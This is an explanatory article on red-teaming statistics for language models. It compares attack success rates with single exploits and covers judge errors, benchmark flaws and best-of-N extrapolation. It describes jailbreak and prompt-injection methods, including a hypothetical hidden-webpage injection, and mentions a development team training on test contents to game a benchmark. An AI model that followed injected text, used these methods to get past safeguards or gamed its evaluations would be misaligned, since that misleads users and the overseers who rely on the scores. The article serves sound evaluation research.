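# Attack success rates and single exploits as reports of adversarial risk

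## Average scores and single exploits as two kinds of claim

Adversarial risk is the harm to expect from people who deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Companies, government institutes and independent researchers study it in AI systems by attacking them, which they call red teaming, and they report their findings in two main forms. An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack goals in a test that the testers judged the attacker to have achieved. An exploit is a specific attack that somebody has shown to work against a specific system. A company's report of a success rate close to zero and a researcher's report of a working attack can both be correct, even though they may look contradictory, because the rate is an average over the goals in a test and the exploit shows only that at least one attack works.

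### The basic terms

An attack is a deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave. Gal (2024), in *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, gives the example of an AI system that provides cooking instructions. If a user asks how to get french fries out of boiling oil, the system should recommend a utensil. A malicious user can attack the system by adding a sentence before the question saying that the kitchen has no utensils. The system may then tell the user to use their fingers, which is the unsafe answer the attacker wanted.

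A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The added sentence would be a jailbreak if the developer had trained the assistant to refuse dangerous kitchen advice and the sentence got past that training. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone other than the user. Suppose a recipe website contains hidden text telling any AI that reads the page to praise a certain brand of frying pan. A user asks the assistant to summarise the recipe, and the response praises the pan. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call this indirect prompt injection in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, because their glossary definition of prompt injection also covers some instructions that users type themselves.

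How much an attack success rate or a single exploit matters depends on what the system can do. As Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, a jailbreak produces bad text in a chatbot without tools, while in an agent with access to files and email the same jailbreak can turn into a command to read, write or send something.

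A threat model specifies who attacks, with what access and resources, and what counts as success. For the cooking assistant, the attacker might be a stranger who has one afternoon, can type questions but cannot change the developer's instructions, and succeeds if the assistant tells anyone to touch hot oil. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defence in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They argue that without one, a security claim is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to, since an attacker with no limits could alter the model.

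A test also needs a judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, to decide whether an attack succeeded. A crude judge for the cooking assistant would search each answer for the word "fingers" and count "never use your fingers" as a success for the attacker. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish the true criterion of success, $s$, from the judge, $J$, that stands in for it during a test.

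### Two formulas

Judges make mistakes, and language models often answer the same prompt differently from one time to the next. Set both complications aside. Let $A$ be the set of attacks that the threat model allows, let $a$ be one attack in that set, and let $s(a)$ equal 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. The average-case quantity is

$$\alpha = \Pr_{a \sim D}[s(a) = 1] = \sum_{a \in A} D(a)\, s(a).$$

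Here $D$ is a probability distribution over the attacks, so $D(a)$ is the chance that attack $a$ is the one that turns up. The symbol $\alpha$ is then the probability that an attack picked at random according to $D$ will succeed. Nobody can usually compute $\alpha$ directly, so testers pick $n$ attacks $a_1, \dots, a_n$, run them, and report the fraction that worked:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s(a_i).$$

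The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) has this form. Its ASR is the number of responses under attack that the judge classed as violations, divided by the number of responses evaluated. It also reports the violation rate for the same requests without an attack. Many studies count goals instead of single responses. The two counts agree when each goal gets one attempt, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends that researchers state which one they used.

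An ASR by itself describes only the attacks that somebody ran. Chouldechova and colleagues compare it to the survival rate in a medical trial, which describes the trial's patients and becomes interesting when it supports an estimate for other patients. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists conditions that together suffice for that step in machine learning generally: the test items are independent of the system under test, they are drawn independently from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. The second condition is a problem here because attackers choose their attacks deliberately and have no reason to choose them according to $D$. Even a very precise estimate of $\alpha$ therefore describes only an attacker who picks at random from $D$.

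The worst-case claim has no distribution in it:

$$\forall a \in A:\; s(a) = 0, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \max_{a \in A} s(a) = 0.$$

The symbol $\forall$ means "for every", so the first version means that every attack in the set fails. The second version is the same claim written as a maximum. Each $s(a)$ is 0 or 1, so the largest value in the set is 0 only when all of them are, and a single working attack makes it 1.

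Everything now depends on $A$, which is hard to define for language models. In older research on image classifiers, the attacker could change each pixel by at most a small amount, such as 8 steps on a scale of 255, so the set was clearly defined. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that researchers on language models almost always allow any input. Even then, the right boundary is unclear. Under a loose definition, a prompt that asks the model to repeat a harmful sentence word for word would count as a success, though it reveals no new weakness.

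Some published figures combine the two formulas. A common measure of robustness, which Carlini and colleagues write out, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'} L\big(f(x'), y\big)\Big].$$

The inner part is the largest error $L$ that any permitted alteration $x'$ of one ordinary input $x$, with correct answer $y$, can cause in the model $f$. The outer $\mathbb{E}$ averages those worst errors over many ordinary inputs. A figure labeled "worst-case accuracy: 60%" is therefore still an average over inputs, with the worst case taken only over what the attacker may do to each one.

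### A system with 1,000 possible attacks

Suppose exactly 1,000 attacks are possible against a system, and only one of them works. If $D$ gives each attack a probability of 1 in 1,000, the average score is $\alpha = 0.001$, or 0.1%. The maximum of $s$ over these attacks is 1, so the claim that the system cannot be broken is false. Both results are true of the same system, and further measurement would not change either.

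Versions of the system with more or fewer working attacks compare as follows.

| Working attacks out of 1,000 | Average score | "No attack works" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | true |
| 1 | 0.1% | false |
| 100 | 10% | false |
| 1,000 | 100% | false |

One published exploit rules out only the top row, "none works", so "few work" could still be true. If $a^*$ is the exploit, then $s(a^*) = 1$, which implies only that the average $\alpha \geq D(a^*)$. In the toy system that lower limit is 0.1%, and for a strange attack that $D$ makes very unlikely it is practically zero.

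The inference from a success rate to the existence of an exploit is stronger, because if $\alpha$ is above zero, some attack in the set must succeed. A company that reports a success rate of 0.1%, with a judge it trusts, has therefore conceded that its system can be broken. An outsider who then publishes an exploit against the system has not contradicted the company, but may have shown which attack works.

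A counterexample must also fall within the scope of the claim. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack outside a defence's stated threat model is useful research but does not break the defence. For example, someone who rewrites the cooking assistant's own instructions has not refuted a claim about strangers typing questions. A buyer whose staff can rewrite those instructions would still want to know about the attack.

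The 0.1% depends on $D$ as well as on the system. An attacker who has learned which attack works will use it every time. This puts all the probability on that attack and raises the average score to 100%, though the system has not changed. A test list that happens to omit the working attack gives 0%.

Suppose many testers each try 100 different attacks chosen at random from the 1,000. Nine in ten will miss the one that works and report 0%. The rest will report 1%, ten times the true average of 0.1%. Rarer failures are even harder to find by sampling. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of showing the failure. Missing it hardly affects the estimate of the average, since 0% is very close to one in a billion, but it would lead a tester to conclude wrongly that the system never fails, even in the worst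 case.

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, think that the worst-case claim hides real differences between models. They imagine a defence for an image classifier that removes 99% of the dangerous alterations around every image. The classifier's worst-case accuracy would still be 0%, the same as with no defence, and researchers would call the defence broken. In the table, this is a move from 100 working attacks to one, which lowers the average from 10% to 0.1% but leaves the last column at "false". In their experiments, however, most of the defences that strong attacks had already broken had not reduced the number of dangerous alterations at all.

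A compromise is to require that most attacks fail. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) sets a tolerance $\rho$ and requires that the model's answer stay correct under a random alteration of the input with probability at least $1 - \rho$. The toy system would pass such a test with $\rho$ at 1%. Olivier and Raj object that this no longer measures robustness against an adversary, because an adversary searches for alterations instead of picking them at random. They instead confine a strong attack to part of the space of alterations and measure how large that part must be before the attack succeeds. A larger part means that working attacks are sparser. This seems better for security, although it requires the space of alterations to have a known shape, as it does for images but not for sentences.

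### Where the two habits come from

Machine learning researchers had good reasons to trust averages. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace the practice to DARPA, the US military's research agency, which had funded years of ambitious promises about machine translation and vision and had trouble telling whether the research was making progress. In the late 1980s it adopted what became known as the Common Task Framework, which combined a concrete problem, public data for building systems, and a score on data that the builders had not seen. Leaderboards grew out of this framework. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes the resulting benchmark as a dataset plus a metric that a research community shares for comparing methods, where the metric reduces performance to a single number. An average over unseen digits is a good way to decide which of two digit readers makes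 fewer mistakes.

Computer security started from a different problem, which was how to prevent all unauthorised use. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder called this "a negative kind of requirement". To prove that a system meets it, one would have to show that the designers had anticipated every possible threat. They reported that penetration exercises on many general-purpose systems had all shown that users could write programs to reach information they had no right to. A success rate would have added little to that finding, because if one program can read everyone's files, the number of other programs that failed hardly matters to the files' owners.

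Researchers who study attacks on language models have inherited both practices. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that red teaming traditionally produced qualitative findings and increasingly produces rates. They accept that some of it serves as an "existence proof", which shows that at least one successful attack exists without trying to measure how common such attacks are. Gal's cooking assistant could be evaluated either way. One evaluator might report the proportion of kitchen questions that it answers unsafely. Another might look for the worst harm a malicious user could cause with it, though the worst harm found is only a lower bound, because a more determined user might cause worse.

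Suppose someone has to decide whether to release the assistant and has only one of the two reports. If they have the score, they don't know which attacks make up the 0.1%, or whether the people they worry about will pick at random or go straight to the one that works. If they have the exploit, they don't know whether fixing it would leave no working attacks or 999. Either way, they still need to know how likely the system's actual attackers are to reach an attack that works, and how much harm those attackers could do with it.

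## How an attack success rate is computed

To compute an attack success rate, testers choose a list of goals, turn each goal into one or more attacks, collect the system's responses, have a judge mark them, and combine the marks into one number. Every step involves choices, and some of these choices can change the result by tens of percentage points even when the system stays the same.

### From a list of goals to a percentage

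To compute an attack success rate for the cooking assistant, testers might write 50 goals, such as making it recommend throwing water on burning oil. Researchers who test general-purpose language models often use an existing list instead, such as AdvBench, a 2023 set of 520 harmful requests, or HarmBench, a 2024 set of 400.

The testers then turn each goal into an attack by changing the plain request, for example by adding a sentence or translating it. They may also send the plain requests unchanged, as a baseline. Before collecting responses, they have to fix the system's settings, especially the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. At zero, the same prompt gives nearly the same response every time, while at a high temperature the responses vary widely.

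The judge turns each response into a 1 for success or a 0 for failure. The cheapest judge is keyword matching, which gives the attacker a success whenever the response contains no stock refusal phrase, such as "I cannot help". Other judges are classifiers, meaning models that developers have trained to label text as harmful or harmless, and general-purpose language models that follow written marking instructions. One published set of instructions, StrongREJECT, has the judge model rate each response on a few scales and combines the ratings as follows:

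$$z = (1 - r)\,\frac{u + c - 2}{8}.$$

$r$ is 1 if the response is a refusal and 0 otherwise, while $u$ and $c$ are ratings from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing the response is. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* counts a response as a success when $z$ is above 0.5. A response rated 3 on both scales scores 0.5 and fails, but raising one rating to 4 brings the score to 0.625, which passes.

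Finally, the testers combine the marks into a rate. If each of the 50 goals gets one response and the judge marks 10 of them as successes, the rate is 20%. With five responses per goal, the judge might mark 20 of the 250 responses as successes, spread over 15 goals. The rate is then 8% if the testers count responses and 30% if they count goals with at least one success.

A measured rate therefore depends on the whole procedure. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) lists the factors as the model, the attack method, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling. Changing any factor other than the model will change the rate even though the model is the same.

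### What the number estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues complain that researchers tend to settle how they will measure before they have said what they are measuring. Their remedy is to write down a "probabilistic threat model" first. It has three parts: the true success criterion $s$, a distribution $G$ of the goals that matter, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's access, resources and method. Together these fix the quantity that the test is supposed to estimate:

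$$\alpha = \Pr_{g \sim G}\big[s(R(g), g) = 1\big].$$

Here $g$ is a goal and $R(g)$ is the response the attacker obtains for it under the stated conditions. $\alpha$ is the probability that an attacker of this kind achieves a goal drawn at random from $G$. The ASR estimates $\alpha$ from a finite list of goals, using the judge's marks in place of $s$.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for a meaningful comparison of two rates, and meeting both is sufficient. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the difference between the two values of $\alpha$ must bear on the claim. A medical trial that compared two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under an old one would fail this requirement, however many patients it enrolled. The second is measurement validity, which means that each ASR must be a good estimate of its own $\alpha$. This depends on how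 well the list represents the goals that matter and how well the judge's marks agree with the true criterion.

A precise definition of an unsafe response is of little use by itself. If a tester defined an unsafe response as one that contains the word "hibiscus", a computer could mark every response without error, but the resulting rate would have nothing to do with safety.

### Comparisons between different quantities

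*Comparison requires valid measurement* takes its main example of incoherence from a 2023 paper that introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies the model's settings and leaves the request unchanged. The paper compared it with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack in which a computer searches for a string of characters to append to the request. The paper reported success rates of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2.

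The two rates measure different things. For GCG, the researchers ran 500 steps of search and then generated one response per request, so the 0.31 is the share of requests for which that single response succeeds. For Generation Exploitation, they generated 8 responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. The 0.89 is therefore roughly the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses succeeds. If each response independently had only a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries would be $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98%. Generation Exploitation may still be better than GCG, but these two rates can't establish that.

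Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much repetition alone raises the success rate. A large study of 17 jailbreak methods had given each method about 50 tries per request, but its baseline was a single try at the plain request. For the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, that baseline was 0.31. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests to the same model 50 times each at a high temperature, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of them. The best jailbreak in the original study had scored 0.88 (±0.04), and most of the others were below 0.6. The two experiments used different judges, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 has no clear meaning. But the result suggests that a jailbreak given many tries should be compared with a baseline given equally many, and that some published methods would not beat that baseline.

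Comparisons between kinds of harm have a similar problem. A system may score worse on adult content than on crime because the test's requests about adult content happen to be easier to succeed with. The comparison would make sense if both sets of requests came from real users, since the rates would then measure how often the system fails on each kind in practice.

### Goals that do not represent the risk

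Even when two rates are comparable in principle, a poor list of goals can make them misleading. The study of 17 methods used 160 requests, ten in each of 16 categories, that were supposed to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. The models complied with many of them without any jailbreak, with baseline success rates between 0.31 and 0.52 depending on the model, and 0.8 or more in some categories. One request in the adult content category asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and answering it would not violate the policies on any reasonable reading.

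Chouldechova and colleagues compared each of the ten requests on political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two requests that did not violate the policy. Several ask whether the model can do something forbidden but don't ask it to do it. The original study had reported success rates above 0.80 in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented this as a failure of OpenAI's prohibition. With these requests, a high rate could largely reflect helpful answers to permitted questions. The clear violation asked how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages, and Llama 3 refused it in the study's published examples.

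Repetition within the list is another problem. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that over 45% of the requests in AdvBench are near-identical to at least one other. With a looser threshold for similarity, only about 11% of the requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench had much less duplication. If a list contains ten versions of one request, a system's handling of that request counts ten times in its score. An error bar that treats AdvBench's 520 requests as independent will also be too narrow, because near-duplicates add little information.

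Golchin and Wetter also object that many requests in both datasets state harmful intent openly, with phrases such as "without getting caught", which a real attacker would be foolish to use. A model could do well on these requests by reacting to the alarming words. This seems plausible, but the supporting word counts cover only the two datasets, so the contrast with real attackers is based on general knowledge of how attackers behave.

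### Judges that disagree about the same response

The judge stands in for a criterion that researchers seldom write down. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left the definition to the judge they used.

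Wan and colleagues describe a model that responds to a request for fake news with an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that the story is false. Keyword matching counts this as a successful attack because the response contains no refusal. A classifier's verdict may depend on whether its categories of harm include misinformation. A person might say that the response couldn't harm anyone. These judgments can differ partly because success can mean either that the model did what the attacker asked or that its output could do damage.

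They then had eight judges from the literature mark the same 1,040 responses to the GCG attack, half from a Llama 2 model and half from a Llama 3 model. The judges were unanimous on nearly 90% of the responses, rejecting 918 and accepting 10. But they split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that a human annotator had marked as successes. Depending on the judge, the attack success rate for a model was anywhere from 1.9% to 7.7%.

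In one comparison, the choice of judge changed which model had the higher attack success rate. The HarmBench classifier put Llama 2 at 4.4% and Llama 3 at 1.9%, while OpenAI's moderation tool put them at 3.5% and 7.7%. The human labels showed little difference, at 4.2% and 5.0%. Wan and colleagues traced the gaps to particular mistakes by the judges. The HarmBench classifier missed many of Llama 3's responses to requests for misinformation. The moderation tool, which reads only the response, flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs or weapons. The HarmBench gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the human labels came from one person, the paper's first author.

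The cutoff on a rating scale also affects the success rate. One judge in the experiment rated responses from 1 to 5. Counting ratings of 3 or higher as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* found larger differences. It tried eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 AdvBench requests after removing near-duplicates. Its three judging procedures were keyword matching, a classifier, and the language model Qwen3 following the StrongREJECT instructions. The rates below are averages over the three models.

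| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fictional scenarios | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranks as the best of the eight attacks under keyword matching and the worst under Qwen3. When the researchers read the 50 responses that their scoring model had selected for Vicuna, one of the three models, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such a response counts as a success under keyword matching because it contains no refusal, but it gives the attacker nothing useful. The other rows show that the judges differ in more than strictness, since the classifier gives translation a much higher success rate than Qwen3 does and fictional scenarios a much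 lower one.

Some of these gaps arise because the procedures handled multiple responses to the same goal differently. Keyword matching counted a goal as achieved if any response passed, while the classifier scored only the one response that a separate model had picked. Nobody systematically checked Qwen3's marks against human labels, so the table shows how much the procedures differ but not which is right.

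Commercial users face the same problem when they run a vulnerability scanner, a program that sends a large stock of attacks to a model and reports a success rate for each type. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak, a popular open-source scanner whose built-in judges are mostly simple rules. They had a language model judge the same responses. It disagreed with Garak's judges on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six, including 97% in a category called "Misleading".

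Erez and colleagues used another language model as a referee to find out which judge was better. They first checked the referee against a person on 200 responses, and the two agreed 93% of the time. In the 22 unstable categories, the built-in judges matched the referee on 72% of responses and the language-model judge matched it on 89%, though the built-in judges were more accurate in four of those categories. They estimate that a reported rate can be off by as much as 33 percentage points in either direction, depending on the judge.

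### How judge errors change the rate

When judges disagree about a response, at least one of them is wrong by any given criterion. To see how a judge's mistakes affect the rate, suppose $s$ is settled and each goal gets one response. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that the judge marks as successes.

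A fraction $\alpha$ of the responses are real successes, and the judge marks a fraction TPR of these as successes, which contributes $\text{TPR} \cdot \alpha$ to the rate. The other $1 - \alpha$ are real failures, and the judge's mistakes on these contribute $\text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha)$. On average, therefore,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha).$$

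Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally vulnerable systems can get different scores from the same judge. In their example, attacks succeed half the time against both system A and system B, so $\alpha = 0.5$, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. But it makes different kinds of mistakes. For A, the figures work out to a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, and for B to 0.90 and 0.30. The expected scores are

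$$\begin{aligned}
\text{A:} \quad & 0.76 \times 0.5 + 0.16 \times 0.5 = 0.46,\\
\text{B:} \quad & 0.90 \times 0.5 + 0.30 \times 0.5 = 0.60.
\end{aligned}$$

B looks considerably worse than A, although the two are equally easy to attack. A larger test would only make this false difference look more certain. Reporting the judge's accuracy would not help either, because it is 80% on both systems.

If testers know the two error rates, they can solve the formula for $\alpha$:

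$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which epidemiologists have used since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It gives $(0.46 - 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5$ for system A and $(0.60 - 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5$ for B. In practice, the testers have to estimate the error rates separately for A and B, using responses that people have labeled. When TPR and FPR are close together, the small denominator greatly magnifies any error in these estimates.

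False positives distort the score most when real successes are rare, as they are for a well-defended system. Suppose that attacks succeed 1% of the time and that the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05. The expected score is $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99$, or about 5.9%, and most of those "successes" are misclassified failures. Repeated attempts add to the problem because each failed response is another chance for a false positive. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed responses, independently each time, then with 50 responses per goal it will count about 39.5% of goals as achieved even if no attack works.

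There is good evidence that judges' error rates vary between systems and attacks. One group of attackers noticed that their judges often mistook the distinctive safe responses of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for harmful ones, which rarely happened with other models. The same group published success rates under two judges. A set of rules gave 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language model gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order.

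*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured such errors on a larger scale, running five attacks on four open models and collecting human labels for 6,642 responses. It then tested four published judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and many did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. On responses to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for a Llama model and 58% of the time for a Gemma model. Agreement among the judges did not show that they were right, since on some kinds of request they were nearly unanimous and wrong.

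The researchers asked people to label only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, because labeling thousands of plain refusals would have used up their budget. This left out most of the easy cases, so the result does not show that judges get half of all responses wrong. It is more relevant to the attack success rate, which counts only flagged responses.

The researchers also corrected rates computed as in published work by multiplying each by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people confirmed as harmful. In one comparison, this moved an attack that generates many random variations and keeps the most promising response from the highest rate to the lowest. Such an attack gives the judge many chances to flag a harmless response by mistake, and then selects those responses. The correction removes these false positives but doesn't add back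 successes the judge missed, so the corrected rates may be too low.

The human labelers were told to mark a response as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not have worked. StrongREJECT instead scores how specific and convincing the response is. Some of what the study counts as judge error may therefore reflect different definitions of success.

### When a consistent test can track change

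A developer might reply that none of this matters for how they use the rate. They aren't trying to learn the true $\alpha$ or compare themselves with a competitor. They run the same test on every version of one system to see whether it is getting better, just as someone can track weight loss on a bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high. Kaur makes a similar but broader reply, accepting the criticisms of current tests but arguing that safety benchmarks can still support specific claims and so are not close to worthless.

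The formula shows when the developer is right. Let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be the true rates for the old and the new version. If the goals and attack conditions are the same and the judge has the same TPR and FPR for both versions, subtracting one expected score from the other gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}_2] - \mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}_1] = (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})(\alpha_2 - \alpha_1).$$

If the judge is better than chance, so that TPR is larger than FPR, the score will on average move in the same direction as the true rate, but by less, because $\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$ is less than 1 for an imperfect judge. Suppose the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, and an update cuts the true rate from 10% to 5%. The expected score falls from 13.5% to 9.25%. Both figures are too high, but the developer correctly concludes that the update helped.

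Now suppose that the update also replaces the system's one-line refusals with long explanations of why burning oil is dangerous. If the judge sometimes mistakes these explanations for compliance, its FPR might rise to 0.12. The expected score for the new version is then $0.90 \times 0.05 + 0.12 \times 0.95$, or 15.9%. The score has gone up even though attacks succeed half as often. This is a problem for the developer's reply, because safety updates often change the style of refusals. The moderation tool that flagged refusals for mentioning bombs made this kind of mistake.

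Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a large shift of this sort outside security, when language models judged answers to exam questions. In biology, one judge's $\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$ was about 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Correcting both models' biology scores with a single set of error rates led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better.

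How often this happens between versions of one system is less clear. Erez and colleagues found that the uncertainty due to the judge depended mainly on the type of attack and was similar across three quite different models, which favors the developer. The gap between 45% and 58% for the HarmBench classifier counts against the developer. Large differences are more reliable in either case. Under all eight judges in the experiment by Wan and colleagues, an attack that tampers with the model's internal workings succeeded far more often than GCG, by 58 to 91 percentage points depending on the judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Vicuna had the highest average rate of the three models under every procedure. The choice of judge is therefore unlikely to explain a drop from 60% to 5%, but a change in style could easily explain a drop from 6% to 4%.

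The goals must also remain a fair test. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a development team that trains a new version on the test's contents without the testers' knowledge. When the testers repeat exactly the same procedure, the improvement they measure may be confined to the requests on the list. A fair comparison doesn't always require the same procedure, either. To compare the risk of toxic speech in English and in French, testers need the same definition of toxic speech but different requests and probably different judges.

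A developer who wants to rely on the trend can check the main assumption with fairly little work, by having people label a sample of responses from both versions and comparing the judge's error rates. Fiedler recommends this check before anyone applies one correction to two models. The sample should include responses that the judge rejected, since any successes it missed will be among them. Saving every response also helps. If a company updates the model behind the judge, the developer can have the new judge mark the old responses again, so that the same judge scores both versions.

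## How the number of attempts changes the score

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. Someone who wants a single dangerous answer from a chatbot loses little by getting 99 refusals first, so a success rate based on one attempt per goal can badly understate what this person will achieve. This happens when every goal has a small chance of success on each attempt. The rate can be about right if a few goals have a large chance and the rest have almost none. Both cases can produce the same single-attempt rate.

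### The formula for repeated attempts

Take one goal, and suppose that each attempt at it succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the other attempts. A single attempt fails with probability $1-p$. Probabilities of independent events multiply, so all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

ASR@k is the share of goals that the attacker achieves at least once in $k$ attempts. Its expected value is the average of this expression over all the goals in the test, each with its own $p$. Averaging the $p$'s first and putting the result into the formula can give a very wrong answer.

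Suppose attackers pursue the same 100 goals against two cooking assistants. Against one, the even assistant, each attempt at any goal succeeds with probability $p = 1\%$. Against the other, the lopsided assistant, attempts at one goal always succeed and attempts at the other 99 never do.

| Attempts per goal | Even assistant | Lopsided assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
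| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 1% |

Both assistants score 1% on a single attempt, and no amount of precision in that score would tell them apart. These are the two extremes. If $m$ is the average single-attempt rate and attempts are independent, then

$$m \;\le\; \text{ASR@}k \;\le\; 1-(1-m)^k.$$

ASR@k reaches the upper limit when all goals are equally easy, and it stays at the lower limit when attempts at each goal either always succeed or always fail. Uneven difficulty lowers the score because further attempts at a goal the attacker has already achieved don't raise it.

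### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Testers who have run enough attempts can compute ASR@k directly. If $c$ out of $n$ recorded attempts at a goal succeeded, the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from those $n$ include a success is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The average of this over the goals estimates ASR@k. But $n$ must be at least $k$, and 1,000 attempts at each of 159 goals means generating and judging 159,000 responses.

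A method that needs fewer attempts is to run 100 per goal, take the observed success rate as $p$, and put it into the formula for repeated attempts. This can mislead when a goal is hard but not impossible. If the true success rate is 0.5%, there is a 61% chance that all 100 attempts will fail. The tester then records $p$ as zero and predicts that no attempt will ever succeed, although 1,000 attempts would have an over 99% chance of at least one success.

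Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer a better method, SABER, in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. An attacker who uses best-of-N sampling generates many versions of an attack, for example by randomly changing letters in the request, and needs only one to work. SABER assumes that attempts at the same goal are independent and have the same chance of success, and that this chance varies from goal to goal according to a Beta distribution. A Beta distribution covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, with a mean of $a/(a+b)$. A small $a$ means that many goals have a chance of success close to 0, and a small $b$ means that many have a chance close to 1.

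Under these assumptions, the expected share of goals that survive $k$ attempts is

$$1-\text{ASR@}k=\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{b+j}{a+b+j}.$$

Each factor is the chance that one more attempt fails against a goal after $j$ attempts have failed. The factors rise toward 1 because the goals left after many attempts are mostly hard. When $k$ is large, the product shrinks roughly in proportion to $k^{-a}$, so $a$ determines how fast the share of unbroken goals decreases.

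To use SABER, testers run $n$ attempts per goal, find the values of $a$ and $b$ that make the observed counts most likely, and extrapolate from the rate they have already measured:

$$\text{ASR@}k \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{k}\right)^{a}.$$

Suppose 25% of the goals have survived 100 attempts and $a$ is 0.37. Making ten times as many attempts multiplies the surviving share by $0.1^{0.37}$, or about 0.43. That leaves 10.7% of the goals, so the predicted ASR@1000 is about 89%.

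Feng and colleagues tested this on all 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. For each combination, they ran 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests to measure the true ASR@1000. They then used SABER to predict it from only 100 of those attempts per request. Its predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method. The largest error was about 6 points, when SABER predicted 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%. SABER can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. In one case it predicted 466 attempts per goal to reach 95%, and the actual number was 484.

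This is impressive for a model with two parameters, but the Beta distribution doesn't always fit. It passed a statistical check for 9 of the 12 combinations. Feng and colleagues attribute the three failures to borderline results or to too many goals with success rates near 0 or 1, though the predictions for these combinations were still fairly good. A more basic problem is that a Beta distribution has no goals with $p$ exactly zero, so the predicted ASR always approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. That would be wrong for a system like the lopsided assistant. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a fraction $\pi$ of goals never succeed and the score levels off at $1-\pi$. But $\pi$ would be difficult to estimate from 100 attempts, because a goal with $p = 0.01\%$ would almost always look the same as an impossible one.

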